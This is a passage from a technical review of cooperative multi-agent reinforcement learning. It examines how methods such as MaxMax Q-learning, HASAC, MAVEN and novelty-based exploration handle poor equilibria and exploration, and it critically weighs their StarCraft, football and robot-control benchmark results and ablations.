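MaxMax Q-learning, introduced in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains each agent without using its partners' actions, unlike Pareto Actor-Critic and QMIX. Each agent learns to predict a range of possible next states from the current state and its own action. Much of the uncertainty comes from what its partners might do. The agent draws 15 possible next states from the range, adds the one that occurred, and updates its estimate of the action's value towards that of the best one, counting both the immediate reward and the estimated value of what follows.

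The paper's experiments tested this on tasks in which two agents must enter a target area together and receive a penalty at every step when only one is inside. The table gives average returns over eight seeds, and returns closer to zero are better.

| Method | Fixed target, penalty 0.2 | Fixed target, penalty 0.5 | Moving prey, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMax Q-learning | −15.7 | −18.0 | −35.3 |
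| Hysteretic learning | −19.1 | −50.1 | −49.4 |
| Independent learning | −30.9 | −60.3 | −56.6 |
| I2Q | −33.2 | −60.5 | −56.7 |

Hysteretic learning, which gives less weight to bad outcomes, nearly matched MaxMax at the smaller penalty but usually failed at the larger one. I2Q also learns as if partners will act optimally, but it needs an extra value function over pairs of states, which may have been inaccurate, according to the paper. At the larger penalty, returns for independent learning and I2Q barely varied between seeds, as one would expect if every run had learned to stay outside.

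With the ordinary rewards for the fixed-target task, MaxMax eventually did about as well as independent and hysteretic learning, so its advantage on that task seems to come from handling the penalty. On a longer task, in which agents could collect cargo before entering the target, MaxMax had a higher average return than hysteretic learning (−215 against −234), but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

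The theory behind MaxMax assumes deterministic transitions. Random transitions could mislead it, as they do other optimistic learners, although it still did best in a simple two-agent game with moderate noise added. According to the paper, the sampling error may also grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Negotiating a joint action

In *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023), agents work out a joint action by repeatedly revising a set of random proposals. Agent 2 takes into account agent 1's part of each proposal, agent 3 takes into account the parts of agents 1 and 2, and so on. The revisions move the proposals towards joint actions with higher estimated values while keeping the proposals spread out. Sheng and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the best joint policy. In practice, neural networks learn to produce the revised proposals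 directly from random numbers, and each agent also receives the random numbers of the agents before it.

In Particle Gather, one agent controls each particle's horizontal movement and another controls its vertical movement, so four agents must cooperate. A successful joint arrival at the landmark earns 5, and negotiated reasoning scored 4.76. Two of the five baselines, including MADDPG, scored zero because they avoided the landmark. The other three, including multiagent soft Q-learning and a lenient method, scored between −0.5 and −0.9, worse than if they had also avoided the landmark.

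Sheng and colleagues also used a three-agent version of the continuous game with a broad peak of height 0 and a narrow one of height 10. When the higher peak was widest, negotiated reasoning scored 9.6, the lenient method 9.5 and soft Q-learning 8.9. When it was narrowest, negotiated reasoning scored 9.7 and every baseline scored below zero.

Negotiated reasoning got stuck in both tasks when each agent used only its own random numbers. Sharing the numbers lets agents vary their actions together, so they can try a new joint action without waiting for independent deviations to coincide. The method therefore changes both exploration and how agents evaluate actions, and its success alone does not show how much each change contributed. The agents still share random numbers after training, so their joint policy is not a product policy. Larger teams are also difficult, because at least one agent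 must take all the others into account.

### Discarding joint actions one at a time

The method that Tao and colleagues proposed in April 2026 also chooses joint actions in rounds, but each round changes the payoffs instead of the proposals. They illustrate it with this game:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 (optimal) | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 3 (poor) | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 5 (poor) |

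Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, A averages −5.3, B averages −3 and C averages −2.3, so in the first round the agents choose (C,C), which has a payoff of 5. The method then subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with zero. Only (A,A) stays positive, at 3. Against the random partner, A now averages 1 and the other actions average 0, so the agents switch to A. When a further round brings no improvement, the method keeps the previous choice.

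Replacing negative results with zero removes the penalties that surround the optimal joint action. Tao and colleagues prove that, if each round improves on the last, the agents eventually reach the best joint action. They also show that an ideal QMIX fitted to the altered payoffs meets this condition if exploration is rare enough and random deviations change the whole joint action at once. In their predator-prey experiments, the method did best overall and still learned to capture prey at a penalty of 5, where the older methods failed. Unlike QMIX, the method requires communication or central control when the agents act, because each agent needs to know the previous round's joint action and the decision to stop depends on a joint value.

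### Whether the successful agents explored more

Most of these methods succeeded without exploring more than their competitors. When combined with QMIX, CURO reduces the share of random actions from 100% to 5% over the first 400,000 steps and does not raise it again when the penalty returns. Agents that reach the penalised task after that point explore far less than ordinary QMIX agents do when they begin it. In the MaxMax experiments, all methods started with the same 20,000 steps of data collection and then explored 10% of the time. Sheng and colleagues reduced exploration on the same schedule for all methods in most of their tests.

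These results support the view that averaging over partners causes agents to abandon cooperation. But even at equal exploration rates, agents can have different experience, because those that value cooperative attempts more highly make more of them. On Boulder Push, Pareto Actor-Critic earned negative returns during the first half of training, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to agents continuing to try promising joint actions despite early penalties. The methods may therefore succeed partly because their agents continue useful exploration after other agents have stopped.

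Some of these methods also encourage exploration in less obvious ways. MaxMax Q-learning subtracts a constant from every reward during training, which makes rarely visited states look better at first. Removing this adjustment made the method much less effective in a simple continuous game. Tao and colleagues have agents carry out joint actions from different rounds during training, in addition to random ones. Both comparisons therefore change how agents explore as well as how they value failed coordination.

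### Chosen penalties and large teams

The results on these tasks depend heavily on the size of the penalties, which the experimenters chose. Standard StarCraft rewards do not punish a team for losing units, so Shi and colleagues added that penalty to create relative overgeneralization. On the robot tasks, they multiplied the usual penalty for moving backwards by 30 or 100. Success on such tasks shows that a method can overcome relative overgeneralization, but not how often agents would face it under ordinary rewards.

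Agents may avoid cooperating even when a task does not explicitly penalize them for trying. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) presents a task generator that uses a solver to check what cooperation each task requires. The paper confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. A task that appears to test cooperation may therefore let agents avoid cooperating.

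In large teams, agents may never try the good joint action, and changing how they value it cannot help until they do. Tao and colleagues tested this with one-step games in which only a few joint actions earn a positive reward. With three agents and five actions each, one joint action in 25 earns a positive reward, and their method always found the best joint action. With five agents, the proportion falls to one in 625, and the method still usually succeeded. With five agents and eight actions each, it falls to one in 4,096, and positive rewards were too rare for the method to find the best joint action reliably, although it still did better than the other methods.

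Tasks with many steps make the search even harder. Christianos and colleagues estimate that ten agents on a 20 × 20 grid could face 10²⁶ states, each with about a million joint actions. For this reason, when they tested their pairwise version with seven and nine agents, they used only StarCraft tasks whose rewards guide the agents towards success.

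## Comparisons on StarCraft, football and robot-control benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare cooperative learning methods on video games and simulated robots, without adding penalties that would create a poor equilibrium. When one method's score levels off below another's, they often conclude that its agents have settled at a poor equilibrium. They may be right, but nobody has listed the equilibria of these tasks, and scores can level off for several other reasons.

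### The four benchmarks

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit in a battle against an army that follows a fixed script. According to *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent sees only what is near its own unit, and the battle ends when one side has no units left or time runs out. Most maps are named after the armies, so 6h_vs_8z has six hydralisks fighting eight zealots. Researchers report the percentage of test battles won. During training, the team normally also earns rewards for damaging and killing enemies, so the policy with the highest total reward may not win most often.

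In Google Research Football, agents control players against a team of bots, often in short scenarios such as a corner kick. The benchmark score is also a win rate.

Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides control of a simulated robot's body among the agents. Each agent may control one leg of a spider-like robot, or one of the 17 joints of a humanoid that has to stand up. In Bi-DexHands, two simulated hands throw and catch objects or open doors. Researchers report the average total reward per episode for both benchmarks, but nobody knows the highest achievable reward.

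### HASAC's results

Liu and colleagues tested HASAC, their method with an entropy bonus, on 35 tasks from these four benchmarks and two smaller ones, with at least four random seeds per method. They report that it did better than the other multi-agent policy-gradient methods on 31 tasks. The table gives each method's median win rate on StarCraft, in per cent, and includes QMIX, which is not a policy-gradient method.

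| Map | HASAC | HATRPO | HAPPO | MAPPO | QMIX | FOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 97.5 | 92.5 | 83.8 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 23.4 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 90.0 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 46.9 |
| 3s5z | 100.0 | 93.8 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 89.8 | 93.0 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 95.0 | 98.8 | 87.5 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 12.5 |
| MMM2 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 88.8 | 93.8 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.5 | 72.5 | 66.2 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
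| corridor | 90.0 | 88.8 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 82.8 | 0.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 95.0 | 78.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

HASAC's clearest success is on 6h_vs_8z, where it won 95.0% of battles, compared with 85.0% for MAPPO and 76.2% for HAPPO. Standard deviations were only 2 to 3 points for all three methods, so the gaps are unlikely to be luck. On corridor, MAPPO won 97.5% and HASAC 90.0%, but HASAC's standard deviation was 10.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

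Liu and colleagues conclude that HAPPO and HATRPO converged to poor equilibria on the StarCraft maps 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z. They conclude the same about MAPPO and HAPPO on two football scenarios, a corner kick and a passing drill against a goalkeeper, where both methods levelled off at win rates of about 80%. They attribute these results to insufficient exploration, as they do in the matching game.

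A lower score is not enough to show that a method has reached a poor equilibrium. By that standard, HASAC would also have reached one on corridor and on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where QMIX, which has no entropy bonus, won more often. Medians are also a poor way to detect premature convergence, because one run in four can get stuck without changing the median much. If a method gets stuck in a quarter of its runs, there is about a 32% chance that none of four runs will get stuck.

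### Why FOP failed

FOP also rewards entropy, but it won no battles on three of the eight maps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to FOP's individual-global-optimal (IGO) assumption that the best joint policy under the maximum-entropy objective is a product of independent policies. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) argues that this assumption can prevent agents from learning the optimal joint policy even in simple cases.

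A game with two agents and two actions each shows how restrictive it is. The best unrestricted policy plays each joint action with probability proportional to exp(reward/T). This is a product policy only if

r(a,a) + r(b,b) = r(a,b) + r(b,a).

In the two-action game with rewards of 2 and 1 for matching and 0 for a mismatch, the left side is 3 and the right side is 0. When the two sides are equal, an agent gains the same amount from switching actions whatever its partner does, so the agents don't need to coordinate.

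The IGO assumption is therefore false in almost any task that requires coordination. It may have handicapped FOP, but it does not explain why FOP won 93% of battles on 3s5z and none on corridor. Liu and colleagues took FOP's StarCraft results from its original paper instead of running FOP themselves, so differences in training or evaluation may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, FOP's results show that rewarding entropy does not guarantee good performance.

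### Other reasons for a plateau

MAPPO and HAPPO discard experience soon after learning from it, whereas HASAC stores up to a million steps and learns from them repeatedly. Liu and colleagues say that MAPPO, HAPPO and single-agent PPO did not succeed within 10 million steps on the three hardest hand tasks because they need too much data. The same need could have limited MAPPO's and HAPPO's results on other tasks.

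HATD3 is a better comparison because it also reuses old data. It learns deterministic policies and explores by adding random noise to their actions. HASAC outperformed HATD3 on the robot tasks, by a large margin on the hardest hand tasks, so data reuse alone cannot explain HASAC's lead on these tasks. Liu and colleagues did not include HATD3 in their StarCraft and football comparisons.

Some of HASAC's advantage comes from updating agents one after another. On the nine hand tasks, Liu and colleagues also tested a version that updates all agents at once, with the same settings and entropy bonus. This version had a lower average score on every task. When the hands had to catch an object thrown from alongside, it scored 36.4 against 45.9 for HASAC, but on several other tasks the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

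HAPPO may also do worse than MAPPO because its agents share less experience. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) found that MAPPO did much better than HAPPO on StarCraft and attributes this to MAPPO's agents sharing one network. On a map with 25 identical marines, that network learns from 25 times as much experience as each of HAPPO's separate networks. The six hydralisks on 6h_vs_8z are also identical, so HAPPO could do worse there without having converged to a poor equilibrium. Sharing can be a disadvantage in robot control, where the agents controlling a foot and a thigh need different policies.

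The same paper's method, the multi-agent transformer (MAT), outperformed MAPPO and HAPPO on almost all the tasks it was tested on, including StarCraft, football and the hand tasks. MAT does not rely on a maximum-entropy objective. It uses a different kind of network, and its agents choose actions in turn, each taking the earlier choices into account. Scores below MAT's could therefore reflect limited networks or difficulty coordinating separate policies, as well as too little exploration.

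Tuning was also uneven. Liu and colleagues chose some of HASAC's settings separately for each task, including its discount factor and the number of real rewards it adds up before using its critic's estimate. For most of the baselines, they used settings that had worked well in earlier papers. Those baselines might have done better if they had also been tuned for each task.

### How much randomness HASAC rewarded

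The entropy bonus is unlikely to explain all of HASAC's gain on football, because the temperatures were so low. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.0001 in the passing drill and 0.001 for the corner kick, whereas a goal is worth 1 in the environment's standard reward. At a temperature of 0.0001, a Boltzmann policy chooses the best action about 22,000 times as often as one worth 0.001 less, so it is random only among actions of almost equal value.

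In a small game, a bonus this weak could remove a poor equilibrium only if agents lost almost no reward by leaving it. In football, it may still have kept the agents from settling on particular actions too early, since a neural network takes many updates to approach the Boltzmann policy. But HASAC's reuse of data seems at least as likely to explain the football result.

On seven of the eight StarCraft maps, HASAC adjusted its temperature automatically, lowering it whenever the policies' entropy (their randomness) was above a target. Liu and colleagues list a target of minus the number of action dimensions for all their benchmarks. This makes sense for continuous actions, whose entropy can be negative, but the entropy of discrete actions, such as those in StarCraft, is never below 0. If they used this target on StarCraft, the temperature could only fall, and the agents followed a cooling schedule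 instead of keeping a chosen level of randomness.

### Testing whether a team is at an equilibrium

It takes two steps to show that a trained team is at a poor equilibrium:

1. Hold every agent but one fixed, train the remaining agent until it stops improving, and measure how much the team's return rises. Repeat this for each agent.
2. If no agent can raise the return, find a joint policy with a higher return.

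Zhang and colleagues define an agent's Nash gap as the largest gain available to it in the first step. This gap is zero for every agent at both good and poor equilibria.

HASAC's 95.0% win rate on 6h_vs_8z nearly completes the second step for HAPPO, since it shows that a joint policy with a higher win rate exists. But Liu and colleagues infer the equilibria from win rates and learning curves, which don't show whether any agent could do better by changing its policy alone, as the first step requires. HAPPO's team might have won more battles if one of its hydralisks had been retrained while the others stayed fixed. HAPPO's convergence theorem makes an equilibrium more plausible, but it covers only idealised updates.

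Any reliable gain in the first step shows that the team was not at an equilibrium, but a lack of improvement may mean only that the retrained agent got stuck or had too little data. A careful test would therefore retrain each agent both from its existing network and from a new one.

Tests like this on StarCraft, football or robot-control teams are hard to find, but researchers have tried the first step elsewhere. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026), they froze a simulated population whose agents had converged to stable policies, then retrained three randomly selected agents in separate runs, each with a new network. The retrained agents' average reward rose by up to 20% in some settings, so the population was not at a Nash equilibrium. This shows that policies can stop changing before agents have found their best responses, but the size of the gain is a poor guide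 to StarCraft because the simulation modelled how opinions spread. *AI4GCC* (2023) recommends the same test for agents in a simulated climate negotiation, where countries' interests differ.

*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test on a common-reward task, the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can score up to 25 points together. The trained two-player team averaged 24.23 points. In one version of the test, one player looked for improvements during each game by training its network further from the current position, assuming its partner would keep to the original policy. It changed its play only if the expected gain was at least 0.05 points. In another version, the players searched for a new joint policy together, so they could find changes that help only if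 both players make them.

In ordinary Hanabi, the team was already so close to a perfect score that search made little difference. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also tested a harder version with at most two hint tokens instead of eight. Both forms of their search significantly outperformed SPARTA, an earlier search method, in this version, and the joint form did best. They conclude that searching for joint deviations helps.

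These results also imply that the trained team was not at an equilibrium in the harder game. SPARTA provably does not lower a team's expected score, so a single player who outperforms SPARTA must also outperform the original policy. The team was missing some improvements that one player could make alone and others that required both players. But the search changes only the next few moves at a time, so it does not measure the full gain from a best response.

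Another kind of test pairs agents from separately trained teams. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) did this on StarCraft and found that teams trained by the same method with different seeds can settle on different conventions. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) reports an extreme case, in which an actor-critic agent scored over 20 points with the partner it had trained with but close to zero with independently trained copies.

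Different conventions suggest that a task has several equilibria, but these may all be optimal, as in an example from Garrido-Merchán where two agents only need to send the same signal.

### Whether entropy-based methods still lead

HASAC did much worse in a later comparison on SMACv2, the successor to the original StarCraft benchmark. The original maps always start with the same units in the same places. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) explains that SMACv2 randomises unit types and starting positions and uses the game's true sight and attack ranges. The randomisation prevents agents from succeeding by memorising one opening.

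Chen and colleagues compared methods on 15 SMACv2 scenarios, with 10 million training steps and three seeds for the methods they ran themselves. ME-QMIX is their version of QMIX with an entropy bonus and policies aligned with the agents' values. The table gives win rates in per cent. The last row gives the average over the nine scenarios on which they ran HASAC.

| Scenario | MAPPO | QMIX | HASAC | FOP | ME-QMIX |
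|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 58.0 | 70.2 | 22.9 | 37.8 | 75.9 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 37.9 | 57.1 | 70.2 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 35.2 | 50.8 |
| Average of nine scenarios | 42.7 | 50.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 58.9 |

The best and worst methods in this table all reward entropy. HASAC did worse than MAPPO on all nine scenarios, although it had beaten MAPPO on most of the original maps. Chen and colleagues kept HASAC's settings from those maps, and different settings might have helped. HASAC's low scores therefore may not show that it reached poor equilibria, and the same caution should apply to low scores for MAPPO and HAPPO.

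Among methods that learn from reward alone, either ME-QMIX or ME-QPLEX, both by Chen and colleagues, did best on 14 of the 15 scenarios. InQ, which also uses imitation learning, beat both on 10 of the 15. Chen and colleagues say that QMIX and QPLEX tend to reach local optima for lack of exploration, but they too infer this from the scores.

The comparison with QMIX also depends on which QMIX results one uses. For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues took the MAPPO and QMIX results from an earlier paper, which reports a 58.4% win rate for QMIX on the five-unit Terran scenario. When they ran QMIX themselves for a smaller experiment, it won about 68%, close to ME-QMIX's 70%. Most of ME-QMIX's 12-point lead in the main table therefore seems to come from different code or settings. In the smaller experiment, adding the entropy bonus without aligning the policies hardly helped QMIX.

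Methods without a new exploration bonus can also do well on SMACv2. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method, MACA, significantly outperformed every other method tested on the benchmark. MACA improves how agents work out which of their actions contributed to the shared reward.

Success on StarCraft and football may not carry over to other team tasks. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) compared 11 algorithms on tasks without opponents, such as moving shelves in a warehouse, cooking and foraging. Four of the algorithms use exploration incentives, such as curiosity or diversity among agents. Many methods that had led on StarCraft or football did worse than standard ones. Papadopoulos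 and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned methods too closely to the popular benchmarks, which also reward skills such as surviving enemy attacks. HASAC was not among the 11, so its performance on these tasks is unknown.

### Benchmarks that are too easy or too hard

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a method can look strong because of a particular map, team size, reward design, coding detail or random seed. Benchmark difficulty also matters. On most of the original StarCraft maps, the best methods win at least 95% of battles, which leaves little room to detect a better equilibrium. *CTC* (2025) introduced tasks on which QMIX and eight more specialised methods all had a win rate of zero over five seeds. Agents that never win could be at a poor equilibrium, or they could have never found a useful joint action.

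On SMACv2's hardest Protoss scenario, with 20 units against 23, no method in Chen and colleagues' comparison won more than about 24% of battles. The battles are randomly generated, and some may be impossible to win, so nobody knows how much better a team could do.

Newer benchmarks also vary the opponents. *MARPO* (2025) notes that the original StarCraft benchmark's limited range of opponents often leads to overfitting, and describes SMAC-Hard, which mixes several scripted opponent strategies. *StarCraft+* (2025) lets a second learning algorithm control the enemy. This makes the benchmark a harder test of adaptation, but it is less suited to studying poor equilibria because the learning agents no longer all share one reward, and a team's win rate can stop rising because its opponents have improved.

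Simpler simulators could make it much faster to test whether trained teams have reached an equilibrium. SMAX recreates StarCraft-like battles without the original game engine, which makes training much faster (*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, 2026). *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) criticises SMAX because its units can only move and shoot. It offers a richer game in which a standard PPO method trains at about a million steps per minute on one graphics card. At that speed, retraining each member of a ten-agent team for 10 million steps, with its teammates and opponents held fixed, would take less than two hours.

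## Experiments that change only the exploration

HASAC and MAPPO explore differently, but they also differ in how they reuse data, update agents and choose settings, so a gap in their scores does not show which difference caused it. An ablation compares versions of one algorithm that differ in a single component. If that component is how agents try new actions, and the networks, learning rule and amount of experience stay the same, any reliable gap in reward must come from exploration.

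Few experiments change only the exploration. Researchers usually increase exploration by adding a bonus to the reward, which also changes the agents' objective. The studies show that exploration affects what a team learns, but they don't establish that the weaker team had reached a poor equilibrium, because none of them retrains one agent at a time to check.

### Learned randomness and fixed noise

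Liu and colleagues ran two ablations of HASAC on Ant 4x2, a simulated four-legged robot whose four agents control two joints each. In the first, they replaced HASAC's random policies with deterministic ones and added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the actions. The original HASAC earned more reward than the deterministic version, and its results varied less between runs. They conclude that learning random policies helps agents escape poor equilibria.

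However, the deterministic version also had no entropy bonus, so the two versions differed in their objective as well as their exploration. A third version that acted as randomly as HASAC but learned from reward alone would show whether the bonus helped by producing better data or by changing how agents valued their actions.

Fixed noise is also a poor way to discover large coordinated changes. HATD3, a similar deterministic method, used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on these robot tasks, where actions range from −1 to 1. Such noise changes the action for one joint by more than 0.3 in a given direction about once in 740 steps. It changes the actions for four joints that much at the same time, each in a given direction, about once in 300 billion steps.

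The second ablation is cleaner because it varied only HASAC's temperature. Reward was lower at both extremes. At high temperatures the agents stayed too random to use what they had learned, and at low ones, according to Liu and colleagues, they explored too little and settled at a poor equilibrium. The matching game shows the same pattern, but its equilibria are known. On Ant 4x2, a single controller for all eight joints might also do best at a moderate temperature, so repeating the experiment with one would show how much of the effect depends on having separate agents.

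### Adjusting the randomness during training

A fixed temperature can let a useful action become extremely rare. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses this by dividing the gradient of the entropy bonus by the policy's current entropy, so the push towards randomness strengthens as the policy becomes more deterministic. This is equivalent to rewarding the logarithm of the entropy.

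In the matching game, replacing an ordinary bonus at a temperature of 1 with the adjusted bonus at the same strength raises each agent's rate of playing C near (A,A) from about once in 72 billion rounds to about once in 60. The pair then tries (C,C), the best joint action, about once in 3,500 rounds. But each agent still plays C too rarely to make it the other's better response, so both would go on preferring A even though they keep sampling (C,C).

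ADER (Kim and Sung, 2023) gives each agent its own temperature. It learns these temperatures by splitting the team's value into separate values for each agent, as QMIX does, according to *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2026). Different temperatures could help with relative overgeneralization, since an agent can learn its part of a joint action more easily when its partner's actions vary less. But they do not make joint deviations more likely. Two agents that each deviate 10% of the time deviate together in 1% of steps, compared with 0.36% if one deviates 18% of the time and the other 2%.

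### Committing the team to a shared plan

MAVEN, the method that Mahajan and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes agents explore together by giving them a shared random variable, z. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, a small network draws a value of z, and every agent receives the same value.
2. Each agent's action values depend on z, and the agent plays its highest-valued action throughout the episode.
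3. Q-learning trains the action values, as in QMIX, while the episode's total reward trains the network that chooses z.
4. Another network tries to identify z from the agents' behaviour. Training rewards behaviour that makes this easy, so that different values of z lead to different joint plans.

If z has 16 equally likely values and one of them leads to a better joint plan, the team tries that plan once in 16 episodes on average. This frequency does not depend on the number of agents or the number of steps in the plan, whereas the wait under independent exploration grows exponentially with both.

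The shared variable can also remove the valley between equilibria. Suppose that in the two-action game one value of z leads to (b,b) and another to (a,a). If the network chooses the second value with probability x, the expected reward is 1 + x, so any increase in x raises it. The network is then like a central learner choosing between joint actions. This works only if some value of z already leads to (a,a). If every value leads to (b,b), the agents face the original valley whichever value they receive. The pressure to behave differently under different values of z might get them across it, since that pressure does not depend on reward.

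Mahajan and colleagues introduced z for a different reason, to counter the effect of QMIX's representational limits on exploration. MAVEN learns a separate QMIX-style approximation for each value of z, so one can favour a joint action that the others undervalue. MAVEN therefore changes both what the agents can represent and how they explore, and its advantage over QMIX could come from either change.

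Their ten-step test game combines both difficulties. The first state has payoffs that QMIX cannot represent. The two agents must then repeat one joint action through a chain of states and switch to another at the end to get the highest total reward, 13. Any joint action that earns zero reward ends the episode. Over 20 random initialisations, QMIX had a median return of 10 and MAVEN reached 13.

In another test, two marines could reach an enemy through a short corridor or a long one, and the experimenters closed the short one after 5 million steps. MAVEN soon switched to the long corridor, but QMIX never recovered. QMIX's agents were probably exploring little by then, so raising their exploration rate when the corridor closed would have made a fairer comparison.

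The ablations of MAVEN keep the shared variable z and change how it works. On a small StarCraft corridor map, with 16 values of z, choosing z uniformly at random gave worse results than learning which value to choose. Also removing the reward for distinct behaviour made the results worse still. Learning to choose z helped even without that reward. Rewarding distinct behaviour at every step worked about as well as rewarding it over the whole episode.

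Shared randomness therefore helps more if the plans differ and the team learns which ones are worth repeating. None of these ablations tests the value of sharing directly by giving each agent its own draw of z. The negotiated reasoning experiments come closer, since those agents got stuck when each used only its own random numbers.

### Rewarding unfamiliar situations

A shared random plan need not lead anywhere useful. Novelty-based methods direct the search by paying agents to reach situations they have rarely seen. Each agent typically learns from

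task reward + β × novelty reward,

where the weight β sets how much novelty matters.

It is hard to decide what should count as new for a team. Five agents on a 10 × 10 grid have 10 billion possible joint positions, so nearly every joint position they reach is new, and novelty is little help in choosing where to search. CMAE (2021) therefore looks for rarely visited situations in restricted state spaces, which include only some components of the full state. MESE (2023) similarly rewards variety in parts of the state.

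A reward for novelty in separate parts of the state can fail to encourage new combinations of those parts. Suppose two agents have each stood beside a heavy box alone, but never together. A reward based only on each agent's own position would not encourage them to stand there together, because neither position is new.

Two studies from 2026 nonetheless reward each agent for its own novelty. Both use successor distance, a learned measure that is small if an agent often gets from one state to another quickly, and large if it rarely does. At each step, an agent's novelty reward is its distance from the closest state it has already visited in that episode. This favours places that take a long time to reach, while repeated small movements earn little.

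### Dividing the exploration budget

In May 2026, Oh and colleagues asked how large the weight β should be, and whether every agent should have the same one. Their method first sets a weight for the team, which falls along an S-shaped curve as the team's average return rises. It then adjusts each agent's weight according to how consistent its novelty rewards are:

signal quality = mean² / (mean² + variance).

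An agent whose novelty rewards have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 has a signal quality of 0.5 and keeps the team's weight. If the variance is 4 instead, the quality drops to 0.2, and on one of the tasks the agent would get only a tenth of the team's weight. The lower weight is meant to stop an agent with erratic novelty rewards from exploring unproductively and disrupting its partners.

The study used seven tasks and ten random seeds per method. In corridor, two groups of four agents must change places through a narrow gap. In tag, six predators chase two prey that follow a script. The other five tasks are two StarCraft-like battles and three robot tasks. On each task, all methods used the same underlying learner, either MAPPO or its independent counterpart, IPPO. The table gives mean returns. COIN is an earlier method that rewards agents for curiosity and for influencing other agents.

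| Task | No novelty reward | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Full method | MAVEN | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −1,477 | −259 | 190 | −1,584 | −2,729 |
| Tag | 3,622 | 3,542 | 4,930 | 2,329 | 216 |
| Battle, 8 against 9 | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.591 | 0.450 | 0.193 |
| Battle, 27 against 30 | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.447 | 0.238 | 0.120 |
| Ant | 1,659 | 2,509 | 2,940 | 2,282 | 2,724 |
| Ant carrying a ball | 830 | 1,540 | 1,846 | 1,498 | 1,702 |
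| Half-cheetah | 2,720 | 2,746 | 2,870 | 2,398 | 1,678 |

The first two columns come closest to a comparison of exploration alone, since the second version only adds a novelty reward to the first. With that reward, returns rose greatly on corridor and both ant tasks and slightly in the battles, but hardly changed on tag or half-cheetah. The version without it already had a small entropy bonus, which rewards some randomness, so these gains are in addition to any from that bonus.

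MAVEN had a lower mean than the plain learner on five of the seven tasks, and COIN did so by a wide margin. This version of MAVEN used MAPPO or IPPO, so its shared variable could not help by compensating for QMIX's limits. Oh and colleagues chose each method's settings from two or three candidates using a single seed, so better settings might have improved these results. Still, making agents explore together, or giving them more reasons to explore, did not help on most of these tasks.

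Oh and colleagues also compared kinds of exploration on Corridor. They kept their scheme for setting the weights but replaced successor distance with each of three other rewards, using five seeds for each.

| Novelty reward on corridor | Mean return |
|---|---|
| None | −1,477 |
| Random network distillation | −1,626 |
| Policy entropy | −1,297 |
| Visit counts | −1,097 |
| Successor distance | 190 |

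Random network distillation treats a state as new if one network cannot yet predict another's output for it. Rewarding agents for acting more randomly barely improved on giving no bonus, while rewarding them for reaching distant states made a large difference. This is good evidence that the agents needed better-directed search. The three alternatives also used a milder adjustment for signal quality, but that can't explain the gap, because successor distance still averaged about 27 and −83 at the settings on either side of theirs. However, the different rewards may have needed different weights.

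The evidence for dividing the budget between agents is weaker. On tag, the full method earned about 1,540 more than a version with only the team schedule. But Oh and colleagues report that all six predators had similar signal quality there, so the adjustment must have changed all their weights by about the same factor. Most of the gain on tag therefore seems to come from a better overall weight.

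In the larger battle, too, the adjustment for signal quality may have helped simply by making the team explore less. Without it, returns fell below 0.2 when the lowest team weight was 0.3 and almost to zero when it was 0.5. With it, the agents scored 0.447 at 0.3. Oh and colleagues say that the adjustment makes strong exploration safe by limiting exploration by agents with unreliable signals. But it can reduce an agent's weight to a tenth, from 0.3 to 0.03, and a fixed weight of 0.1 for everyone did just as well. Giving every agent the average of the adjusted weights would test whether the reduced exploration explains the improvement.

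The falling schedule may not matter much on corridor either. It lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 as returns rise, with the midpoint of the drop set at a return chosen in advance. Raising that midpoint from 400 to 1,000 left the mean return almost unchanged, at 198. If the schedule uses the same returns as the study reports, a midpoint of 1,000 would have kept the weight at almost exactly 0.5 throughout training.

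On corridor, the full method's lead over a fixed weight (190 against −259) is not statistically significant because results with the fixed weight varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 708 compared with 224 for the full method. The clearer benefit on this task may be that fewer runs fail.

### Exploring without giving up reward

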